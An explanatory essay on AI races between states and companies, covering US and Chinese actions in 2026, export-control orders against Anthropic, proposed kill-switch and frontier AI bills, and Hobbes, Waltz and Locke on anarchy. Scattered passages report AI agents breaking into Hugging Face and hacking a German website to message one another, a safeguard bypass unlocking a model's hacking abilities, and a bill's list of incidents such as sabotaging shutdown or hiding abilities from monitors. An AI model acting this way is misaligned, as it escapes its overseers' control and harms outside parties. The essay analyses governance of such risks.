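# Who restrains states in the AI race? Government power over AI companies and the lack of any authority over governments

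## What is the difference between restraining a company and restraining a state?

A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Each operates under the law of a government that can license it, fine it or order it to stop. Governments also compete over AI for economic and military advantage, but no body above them has comparable powers. Restraining companies and restraining states are therefore rather different problems for people who worry about the pace of AI development.

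In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic disputed the grounds for the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) but complied. By the next day it had shut the models off for every customer, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

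In September the same government accused companies that it had no power to command. In a public advisory, three US security agencies accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai of industrial-scale "distilling", which means training their own models on answers harvested from American ones. The agencies thought this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026). No Chinese company had any duty to obey the advisory. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports that China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States moved against Chinese companies.

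American warnings about the speed of AI development were no more successful. China's foreign ministry answered that they would only disrupt global governance, according to BriefTea's *China rejects US calls to slow down its AI development*, a very short digest of a Guardian article. The research firm Omdia thought that Beijing saw the warnings as an attempt to secure an American advantage. Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Washington for three days and agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents and on further AI talks in November, but ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs. In Shenzhen in November the roles were reversed, with Xi calling for AI to remain under human control and Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*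 (2026).

A government department that orders a company to do something can usually expect it to comply first and argue later. A government cannot give orders to a rival state. It has to offer or threaten something, and the rival, unlike the company, makes the final decision. Even so, a threat from a strong state may well achieve more than an order to a company with good lawyers.

### Why a race is dangerous even when progress is gradual

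*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An *AI race* is competition in which each developer or state hurries because it fears that another will get there first. Two companies that undercut each other's prices are not in a race if each releases its models when it thinks they are ready.

A race reduces *correction time*, the time available to find and fix faults in one AI system before somebody builds or deploys a more capable one. These faults might range from a safety filter that users can bypass with the right prompts to a model that has learned to mislead its testers.

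This matters even if AI capabilities improve gradually. Suppose a team needs eight months to find and fix the serious faults in each new model, and a new model arrives every twelve months. The team finishes with four months to spare. If competition from a rival then shortens the interval to six months, each model adds two months of unfinished repairs. After four models the backlog is eight months, even if each model was only a small and predictable improvement on the last. Real backlogs don't grow this regularly, because some fixes carry over to the next model and a rich company can hire a second team. But the problem arises whenever models come faster than people can find out what is wrong with them.

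The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the same pressure from the front-runner's side in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). A developer close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work, might want to pause at some critical level of capability while its safety staff build and test more safeguards. It has less room to do so if others are close behind and a pause would let a less scrupulous competitor win the race. Bostrom bases this argument on incentives, not measurements. He also sets out the opposite view, that AGI is one more general-purpose technology and competition mostly brings faster progress and better value for consumers. Readers who hold that view have little reason to worry about the problems described below.

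### The argument in five steps

A company's *host government* is the government of the country where the company is based, and its law therefore applies to the company. *International anarchy* is the absence of any authority above states that can make and enforce rules. Trade, diplomacy and long periods of peace all occur under international anarchy, so the term does not mean disorder.

The case for thinking that a race between states is harder to restrain then runs like this:

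1. Competition cuts correction time.
2. A host government can impose a common rule on competing companies.
3. No authority can impose a common rule on competing states.
4. So a race between states lacks a restraint that a race between companies has.
5. So moving AI development from companies to states removes a restraint.

Premises 1 to 3 are empirical, so evidence could overturn any of them. Premises 4 and 5 are inferences. The step to 4 is sound if read narrowly, but the step to 5 needs further support.

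Competition plausibly tends to leave developers less time to correct faults, but the strength of this effect is unknown. Competition can also encourage corrections, since customers leave unreliable products and rivals have good reason to publicise each other's faults. Having no rival doesn't guarantee that a developer will take the time to make repairs, since a developer with a two-year lead might use the time to increase revenue instead.

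**A host government can impose a common rule on companies.** Bostrom assumes that the US government could block a product it judged unsafe, or even halt work on more advanced models until developers met certain standards. The rule has to be common because an order to a single company stops one competitor while the rest continue, perhaps faster. To lengthen correction time across an industry, a government has to slow all the leading companies together, and soon enough to matter. Bostrom doubts that ordinary rule-making could keep up if capabilities rose very fast. A government anxious about a foreign rival also might not want to use the power.

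A more awkward problem for premise 2 is that it is secure only for companies that share a host government. OpenAI and DeepSeek do not. Each government can set conditions for selling in its own market, but neither can write one rule that governs how both companies develop their models. Much of the present competition is of this kind, so in practice a race of companies already can't be neatly separated from a race of states.

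**No authority can impose a common rule on states.** The United States and China can each veto decisions of the UN Security Council, the obvious candidate for such an authority, so it cannot bind either of them against its will. One state can sometimes hold back another without any authority over it. Bostrom mentions that the United States could use its influence over the semiconductor supply chain to hinder foreign projects, or press other countries to ban them. If that worked, the rival would slow down, but there would still be no common rule, because the United States would remain free to go as fast as it liked. The premise still holds, though it matters less if one state has that much power over the others.

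These premises imply that a race between states lacks one restraint, a higher authority, but not that it has less restraint overall. States sign treaties, fear retaliation and accidents on their own soil, and have their own courts and voters. The five steps leave open whether these make up for the missing authority.

**Moving AI development from companies to states removes a restraint.** Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that a government can monitor or seize a company, but "the same constraints do not bind" government-led projects. A *government-led project* here means AI development that a government owns or directs, rather than company development that it regulates. The conclusion that the move removes a restraint also depends on assuming that the government was using its power over the companies, or would have used it when it mattered.

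If a country has five frontier companies racing one another and its government merges them into a single project, the race among them ends. If the nearest foreign rival is far behind, correction time might then increase. If the rival is close, the hurry continues, and the government is now both competing in the race and writing the rules for its own project. Bostrom thinks that keeping company and government separate creates "a kind of dual veto", in which each has significant power and neither can easily act alone. A merger would remove that dual veto. Premise 5 is therefore strongest where the government had been willing to regulate the companies and a foreign rival is close, and weak where the companies' rivalry with each other was the main cause of the haste.

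### Hobbes, Waltz and Locke

The worry about states with nobody above them is much older than AI. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people who live without a common power over them are in a condition of war, by which he meant a standing readiness to fight as well as the fighting itself. His explanation of how they get there would also describe a race. Even people who want only safety cannot be sure of their neighbours, so their most reasonable protection is "anticipation", which means overpowering others before they grow strong enough to be a danger. As a result, people who would have been content with little have to seek more.

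Hobbes expected readers to doubt that such a condition had ever existed. In chapter 13 he conceded that it had never been general among individuals, but he argued that sovereigns in every age have stood "in the state and posture of gladiators", with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours. His remark in chapter 17 that "covenants, without the sword, are but words" concerns individuals, though people understandably apply it to treaties.

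Hobbes then softened his comparison between sovereigns and individuals without a ruler. Because sovereigns in this posture "uphold thereby the industry of their subjects", the misery of those individuals does not follow, and he did not propose a sovereign over the sovereigns. Great powers also have more time to bargain because they are sturdier than Hobbes's individuals, among whom the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth. These reassurances probably do not all carry over to AI. Unlike an idle fort, which harms nobody, a frontier system built in a hurry could do serious damage in peacetime, including to the country that built it.

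The political scientist Kenneth Waltz built *Theory of International Politics* (1979) around the absence of a common power over states. Within a state, some people have the right to command and others the duty to obey, but no state has such a right or duty towards another, so each must look after itself. Waltz compared states to firms in a market, but he noted that governments restrain firms with antitrust law and laws against shooting a competitor. This is the contrast between premises 2 and 3. Waltz did not think that anarchy among states meant constant bloodshed, and he pointed out that the most destructive wars of the century after Napoleon's defeat, such as China's Taiping Rebellion, took place inside states.

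In *Second Treatise of Civil Government* (1690), John Locke warns people who have no common power over them against setting up one that nobody can judge. In section 93 he ridicules the idea that people would guard themselves against "pole-cats, or foxes" and then "think it safety, to be devoured by lions". The foxes are one's neighbours and the lion is an absolute ruler. The fear behind premise 5 is roughly the same, with AI companies in place of the foxes and a government-led project in place of the lion.

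Locke was objecting to absolute power, however, and a government that answers to courts and a legislature does not have it. His objection also applies to a world body strong enough to stop both the United States and China, because no one would have authority over it. Anyone who regrets that no such body exists still has to explain what would restrain it.

### Restraint from outside and restraint from within

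Locke also wrote in section 91 that an absolute prince is in the state of nature, meaning without a common judge, "with all under his dominion" as much as with the rest of mankind. Calling a state unrestrained can therefore mean that no other state or international body can stop it, or that nobody inside it can.

A state can be restrained from outside by other states and, to a limited extent, by international law, or from inside by its own courts, legislature, officials and voters. It can face strong restraint of one kind and little of the other. American judges can halt a federal programme, but no foreign court could enforce a similar ruling against the US government. A small dictatorship that depends on a powerful neighbour faces little restraint from inside and much more from outside.

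In arguments about government-led AI, it is easy to confuse restraint by a country's own voters with restraint from outside. One person says that a government project would be safer because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Another replies that nobody can stop a superpower. Both may be right, even though they seem to disagree.

Premise 3 is about outside restraint, so inside restraint in one country cannot make it false. If an American court stopped an American project, a Chinese one would still be running. Judges and voters who know this may hesitate to use the power they have. Inside restraint slows a race only if it happens in both countries at roughly the same time, or if one country is willing to hold back whatever its rival does. Outside restraint can also fall short, since a treaty that slowed both countries equally might do nothing for a citizen whose own government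 used AI to tighten its hold on power.

Legal powers may also go unused because the people who hold them do not know there is anything to restrain. Congress kept its constitutional authority throughout the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. As Bostrom notes, only a few congressional leaders knew the project existed, and they received very little information about it. Vice President Harry Truman learned of it after President Roosevelt died.

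## What can a government do to stop an AI company?

Most frontier AI laws require companies to disclose information, and very few let an official order a company to stop. When the US government wanted two of Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026, it fell back on an export control law from 2018, and Anthropic obeyed the same evening. This is good evidence that a host government can stop a company, but it isn't enough to establish Premise 2, because a common rule must also slow the company's competitors.

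### Powers already in law

| Power | Who can use it | What triggers it | What the company must do | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | Developing a frontier model; the main duties start at $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | State attorney general | Developing a frontier model, with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation |
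| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | European Commission | Offering a model in the EU; extra duties above 10²⁵ training operations | Document the model; above the threshold, also test it, reduce serious risks and report incidents | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Export Control Reform Act | US Department of Commerce | Giving a foreign person access to controlled technology | Get a licence first | $1 million and 20 years in prison |
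| Defense Production Act | US president | A need of national defence | Put government orders first, answer requests for information | $10,000 and a year in prison |
| Government purchasing | Any government, as a customer | Its own choice of contract terms | Meet the terms or lose the contract | Lost sales |

California's SB 53 was the first American law to regulate developers of frontier models, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's briefing *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. Illinois's SB 315 will add yearly independent audits from 2028. These state laws may help officials find faults, but they don't directly slow any company down. The fines are also small. New York's law covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the fine for a first violation would be less than 0.2% of a company's revenue.

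The European Commission has a stronger power on paper. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and it can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The rules don't cover military uses. The leading American and Chinese companies are also based outside the EU. An American company that objected to a recall could leave the EU market, give up its European revenue and keep developing the model at home.

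The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, is mostly unsuited to stopping an AI company, because presidents use it to make companies produce things sooner. It also lets them demand information, and in 2023 President Biden used it in an executive order that required AI developers to report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025.

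Governments can also refuse to buy from AI companies. In March 2026 the Governor of California (2026) gave two state agencies 120 days to recommend new certifications for state contracting. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Trump told every federal agency in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contract terms. Losing the federal government as a customer evidently did not stop Anthropic, which released two more powerful models that June, when investors valued it at $965 billion.

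Finally, a government can sue. In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI after AI agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). A lawsuit like this can punish a company and perhaps change its habits, but it comes after the harm has been done.

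### The order that took two models offline

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and the text appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Agencies had 60 days to design a review of new models that companies could join by choice. It was to work like this:

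1. The National Security Agency (NSA), the main American electronic spying agency, runs classified tests of how well a model can attack or defend computer systems.
2. The NSA's director decides whether the model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. The company gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The company and the government choose those partners together.

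Trump disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models in section 3(c) of the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described the order as stopping short of formal licensing and noted that a major developer could decline to take part. The review is also narrow, since a model that had learned to mislead its testers but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

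Ten days later, on 12 June, the Department of Commerce used a compulsory power on Anthropic, the "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that a particular activity now needs an export licence. Under the Export Control Reform Act, Commerce can require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or shares it with a foreign national inside the United States, which also counts as an export. Commerce usually sets these requirements in public rules, but it can send is-informed letters about activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. It has sent them fairly regularly to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Those letters concerned particular customers, while the letter to Anthropic concerned every foreign national in the world, a breadth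 that Just Security calls unprecedented.

The government has not published its letter to Anthropic, and Just Security inferred the legal basis from press reports. Later testimony fits that inference. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, discussed the letter as an is-informed letter when members of Congress asked about it, according to S&P Global (2026).

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. It gave no details of the security concern, but officials told the company they had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model. Fable 5 runs on a more dangerous model, Mythos 5, and the safeguards keep ordinary users from accessing Mythos's hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the technique unlocked those abilities in only one instance. Kahn reports that the company also thought the technique would work on publicly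 available models that Commerce had not acted against, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

The order applied to foreigners, but Americans also lost access to the models, which S&P Global attributes to the difficulty of telling American users from foreign ones at scale. An AI company may know a customer's email address and payment card, but it rarely sees proof of nationality. Because mistakes carried criminal penalties, the safe course was to switch the models off for everyone. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company would have had to lock some of its staff out of its best models.

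Negotiations took about two and a half weeks. After Anthropic added more safeguards, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick rescinded the controls on 30 June and the company announced that access would return the next day, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. S&P Global describes the reversal as partial, so some conditions may have remained.

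The department can take a product away from hundreds of millions of people in an evening. But the order only restricted who could use two finished models, so American staff could presumably carry on building the next one. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who briefly served in the Trump administration, speculated that people who fear catastrophe from AI might welcome the order because it could slow development. The loss of foreign researchers might well have slowed it if the order had lasted. The AI critic Gary Marcus thought the order would also persuade Chinese-born researchers to go home, which would have helped China, the rival that worries Washington most.

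### Why critics call the result licensing

On 26 June, with Anthropic's models still offline, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a small group of partners. It had told the government who they were, and it said it was limiting the release at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", because OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

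In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, technology policy specialist Adam Conner argues that these events amount to de facto licensing, in which companies wait for government approval although no law requires it. The administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, he says, though no single step created this system. By his account, OpenAI agreed to a "request" because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

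The best evidence for Conner's reading comes from the government, because Kessler more or less described to Congress a penalty for declining to volunteer. In July, Representative Ami Bera asked him what would make the next AI company come forward voluntarily. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that companies were by now aware of the "tools at our disposal" for restricting the spread of a model if its developer ignored the process in the June order.

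Conner writes for a think tank close to the Democratic Party, and his account of OpenAI's motives rests on circumstantial evidence. A twelve-day delay did OpenAI little harm, and the company had other reasons to please the government, including a contract for classified military work. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that leading companies could gain from helping to choose the "trusted partners" (a term the order leaves undefined), because the scheme would entrench their position against smaller competitors. A company could easily have all these motives and also fear an export control letter. But if the companies are complying mainly because it suits them, we can learn little from their compliance about what they would do if asked to accept a long and expensive delay.

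It is also unclear how common the rule is. Anthropic was in open conflict with the Pentagon when the letter arrived, and some observers suspected that the administration was punishing it. If they are right, the events of June 2026 show only that a government can hurt a company it dislikes, which is much less than premise 2 requires. GPT-5.6 is evidence against that view, because OpenAI was on better terms with the administration and still had to wait. But two companies are too few to show how common the rule is across the industry.

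Publishing the rules would help to settle this. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but declined to release it. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) noted that by mid-October outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether companies could share their models with foreign governments. Outsiders cannot check that officials apply a secret rule equally, even if it binds every company that knows about it. A later step looks more general, as it covers frontier developers as a group. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, has set a 31 December deadline for them to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

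The legal foundations are weak. Trump's executive order cites no statute, and Just Security argues that a president could not lawfully create a compulsory licensing scheme without one. It predicts that the courts would immediately block any attempt. The administration therefore has to rely on powers from other laws, and it is hard to justify treating a chatbot with hacking skills as a matter of weapons of mass destruction.

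The order also went through little formal review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary applications for export licences, but Kessler said that an is-informed letter needed no formal sign-off from them. He told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risk, and that a testing centre elsewhere in Commerce handles such assessments. Skipping the other departments saved time but removed a chance for someone to notice that an order about foreigners would cut off Americans.

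A legally doubtful order can still work for a while. Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from most ordinary court review, and a company that needs its product back within days cannot wait months for a ruling. Anthropic negotiated, so the legal theory remains untested. These legal doubts matter more if a government wants to hold back a whole industry for a year, because the companies would then have the time and motive to sue.

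### Powers that legislators have proposed

Several bills would strengthen the legal basis for stopping AI systems. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026. According to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down.

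The details are in the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The bill applies to a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such a company to act after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

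- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.
- It does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary did not respond within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court. The penalty for defying an emergency order would be up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations.

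Even fines of $20 million a day might not deter the largest companies. A year of defiance would cost $7.3 billion. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) puts Anthropic's valuation at $1.3 trillion when it listed on the stock market in November, so a year of fines would be about 0.6% of that. The bill would also let the Attorney General ask a court to enforce the law. Executives who ignore a judge can go to jail for contempt, which would probably worry them more than the fines.

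The bill would not have authorized the June order, because no covered incident had occurred and officials were acting on a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. It would give the government a narrow, legally secure power in addition to the broad, legally doubtful one that Commerce has already used.

The bill also fits poorly with the incident that people associate with it. Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced it, OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, which began during an internal test of an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to others. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, which explains the mismatch. A lawyer might get around the testing exclusion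 by arguing that an agent inside another company's systems is no longer in a test, but the exclusion of unreleased models would be much harder to get around.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted it to pass before the current Congress ends in early January. According to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), the bill has some Republican support beyond Moran, since Brett Guthrie, chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, backs a kill switch for models that "go rogue". If it doesn't pass in time, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January, when Lieu joins the leadership of a Democratic-majority House.

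Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the broader FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Their original version would have barred states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast, Trahan published a summary on 19 November of a revised version that would let states keep more protective laws, but there was still no bill text at the end of the month. The revision also treats recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs or trains its own successor without human input, as a separate category of catastrophic risk.

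By early December the FRONTIER Act had two competitors, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would organise tests of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. Schiff's bill goes furthest, because a company would need approval before every release of an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. None of the three had become law, but any of them would come closer to premise 2 than the letter to Anthropic did, because an act would bind every company that met its conditions.

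California may move sooner. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill with a kill switch in 2024, then revived the idea in a September 2026 order to state agencies, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). The resulting plan appeared on 18 November. *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the state would set baseline safety standards, which companies now largely write for themselves, and require independent testing from training through deployment. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement. According to Newsweek, companies would have to report most safety incidents within 48 hours instead of the current 15 days.

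Of these powers, the cap on recursive self-improvement matters most for correction time. Nearly all the others concern the release or use of a finished model, so a company can comply with them while building the next model as fast as it likes. The cap would limit how quickly the company could build that next model, even if it never sold it.

Not all AI companies oppose powers like these. Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that California should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk, according to *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky* (Stanciuc, 2026). A court process would be slower than an official's order, but it would make it harder for a governor to single out a company for political reasons.

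Newsom leaves office in January, and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). On 7 December, California lawmakers introduced a package that includes emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports. Attorney General Bonta backs "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*. If the package passes, it will apply to several of the leading companies because they are based in California. However, a company can move to Texas much more easily than to another country, and Congress could still override state law.

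### Where these powers run out

No American power in the table allows an official to stop a training run in a Chinese laboratory. A government can close its market to a foreign developer, but this works badly if the developer has published its model's weights, the numbers that the model learns in training, because anybody who downloads them can run the model on suitable hardware. American officials have been considering whether to restrict Chinese models of this kind, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, according to an article on the website of Congressman Ted Lieu. A ban might keep such models out of large American companies, but it could not delete the copies that people already have.

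The same problem arises with American models once their weights are public. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company would have to be able to stop its model from running, which it can do only on computers it controls. The bill would exempt personal, academic and non-commercial users, and any operator that earned less than $500 million from the model. Kahn reports that the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, commenting on the June order, noted that earlier attempts to control the export of software, such as strong encryption in the 1990s, had generally failed.

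Most of these powers also don't reach models that a company uses only internally. The 30 days of government access under Executive Order 14409 come before a planned release, so they never begin if no release is planned. Export controls apply to internal models only if the company has foreign staff or sends the technology abroad. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that an unreleased model can cause trouble outside the company. Internal models may also matter more to the race than released ones, since companies use them to build the next ones. Hashim and colleagues mention a report suggesting that AI has dramatically accelerated development at Anthropic. A rule that applied only to released models might encourage companies to keep their best systems to themselves.

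Finally, officials depend on the companies to tell them what is going on. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked a German website and turned it into a message board for one another. The public learned of this in September, when Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and "kept it under wraps" (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). Shorter reporting deadlines would help only partly. The Kill Switch Act, for example, would give a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, but a company that monitors its agents badly may not notice for months.

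Outside auditors could make officials less dependent on the companies for information, if the companies let the auditors see unreleased models. Officials could also get information from a company's competitors and business partners. The Wall Street Journal reported that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had raised concerns with the White House about the safeguards on Anthropic's models before Commerce sent its letter. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and also sells its own AI models. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny the report, but told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call".

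## Will a government competing with another country slow down its own AI companies?

A government that can slow its AI companies may not want to, and competition with another country is one of the main reasons. Suppose three American companies compete with each other and with one Chinese company. If one American company spends two extra months testing each new model, it falls behind all the others. If the US government makes all three American companies do the tests, none of them loses ground to the other two, so a cautious company may welcome the rule. But all three lose two months per model to the Chinese company, so an eight-month lead would be gone after four models.

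Requiring the same tests for any model sold in the United States would protect American companies at home, but not in other markets. They would lose less there if they could test a model while preparing its launch.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for governments' policy of giving up safety rules to win the AI race. He argues that this policy makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow development enough to matter, and being first adds more to national security than hasty deployment takes away. He rejects all three assumptions. But even if he is right, a government that believes them will be reluctant to regulate.

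### The order that Trump at first refused to sign

The best-documented example is the drafting of Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary review of new models. The White House began work on it because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days of access to the most powerful models before their release. Technology companies pushed for 14 days, according to press reports cited by Pigman (2026), in *Who killed Trump's AI order?*

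Trump called off the signing of the AI executive order a few hours before the ceremony planned for 21 May 2026, which AI executives had been invited to watch. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*).

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser until March, had reportedly phoned him that morning to warn that the order would hurt the United States in its race with China. Officials had believed Sacks supported the order, but the night before he began to worry that a voluntary review could later become mandatory. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, had also lobbied Trump. Musk and Meta replied that the two men spoke to Trump only after he had decided.

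Trump signed a nearly identical order twelve days later. The main change was that the review period fell from 90 days to 30, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The order kept the core of the draft, including the classified testing, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

Little was therefore lost in practice, since companies could have declined the longer review too. Still, a president who hesitates over a voluntary review would probably resist a compulsory delay much harder. China may not have been the real reason, though. *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source who said the signing fell through mainly because Trump "just hates regulation". If so, competition with China gave him a respectable public reason to do what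 he already wanted.

### The attempt to override state laws

Federal politicians have used the same argument against rules set by US states. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. Abiri writes that the moratorium's supporters warned the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

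Trump tried again in December 2025 with an executive order called *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and California's SB 53 took effect the following month.

According to Wu's *Techno-Federalism*, US states have led on AI regulation while the federal government has played a smaller role. One likely reason is that governors don't conduct foreign policy, and voters are unlikely to blame them if China pulls ahead. This is a problem for premise 2, because the federal government has the most power over AI companies but also the strongest reason not to use it.

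### Guardrails without "robust regulation"

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and Altman and Musk publicly agreed. When asked whether the industry should slow down, Trump answered that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Boak, 2026, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*).

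Trump soon became more flexible. On 29 September he announced an accord with AI companies on internal and external reviews of their technology, which the headline of Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) calls self-policing. According to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026), he told CBS in November "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. Ten days later he told foreign leaders in Shenzhen that AI had some "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that he opposed "any form of robust regulation". Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) notes that his administration had just tightened its controls on Chinese access to advanced chips.

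These statements are fairly consistent if Trump accepts only rules that don't reduce the United States' lead. Chip controls easily meet that condition because they slow the other side, but a rule that held back every American company for six months would not.

Trump also told CBS that China had no such restrictions, which is wrong. Since 2023 China has required companies to undergo security assessments before offering generative AI to the public, and Abiri reports that the assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot, Ernie, by about six months. Chinese officials seem to feel the same pressure as American ones. They dropped a blanket licensing requirement from the draft rules, and some scholars think this was meant to help Chinese companies compete, although Abiri warns that outsiders have to infer Beijing's motives from public statements and revised texts. The rules also require AI services to adhere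 to "core socialist values", so political censorship may account for part of Ernie's delay.

### Why the same government restricted two companies

The Trump administration restricted two of Anthropic's models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 within about five weeks of Trump's refusal to sign the voluntary order. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the administration's mix of anti-regulatory speeches and case-by-case intervention a "shadow AI policy". *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk intelligence company RANE, warned that such limits could hand a victory to China's AI companies. Trump had given much the same reason for his refusal in May, but his administration still imposed the restrictions.

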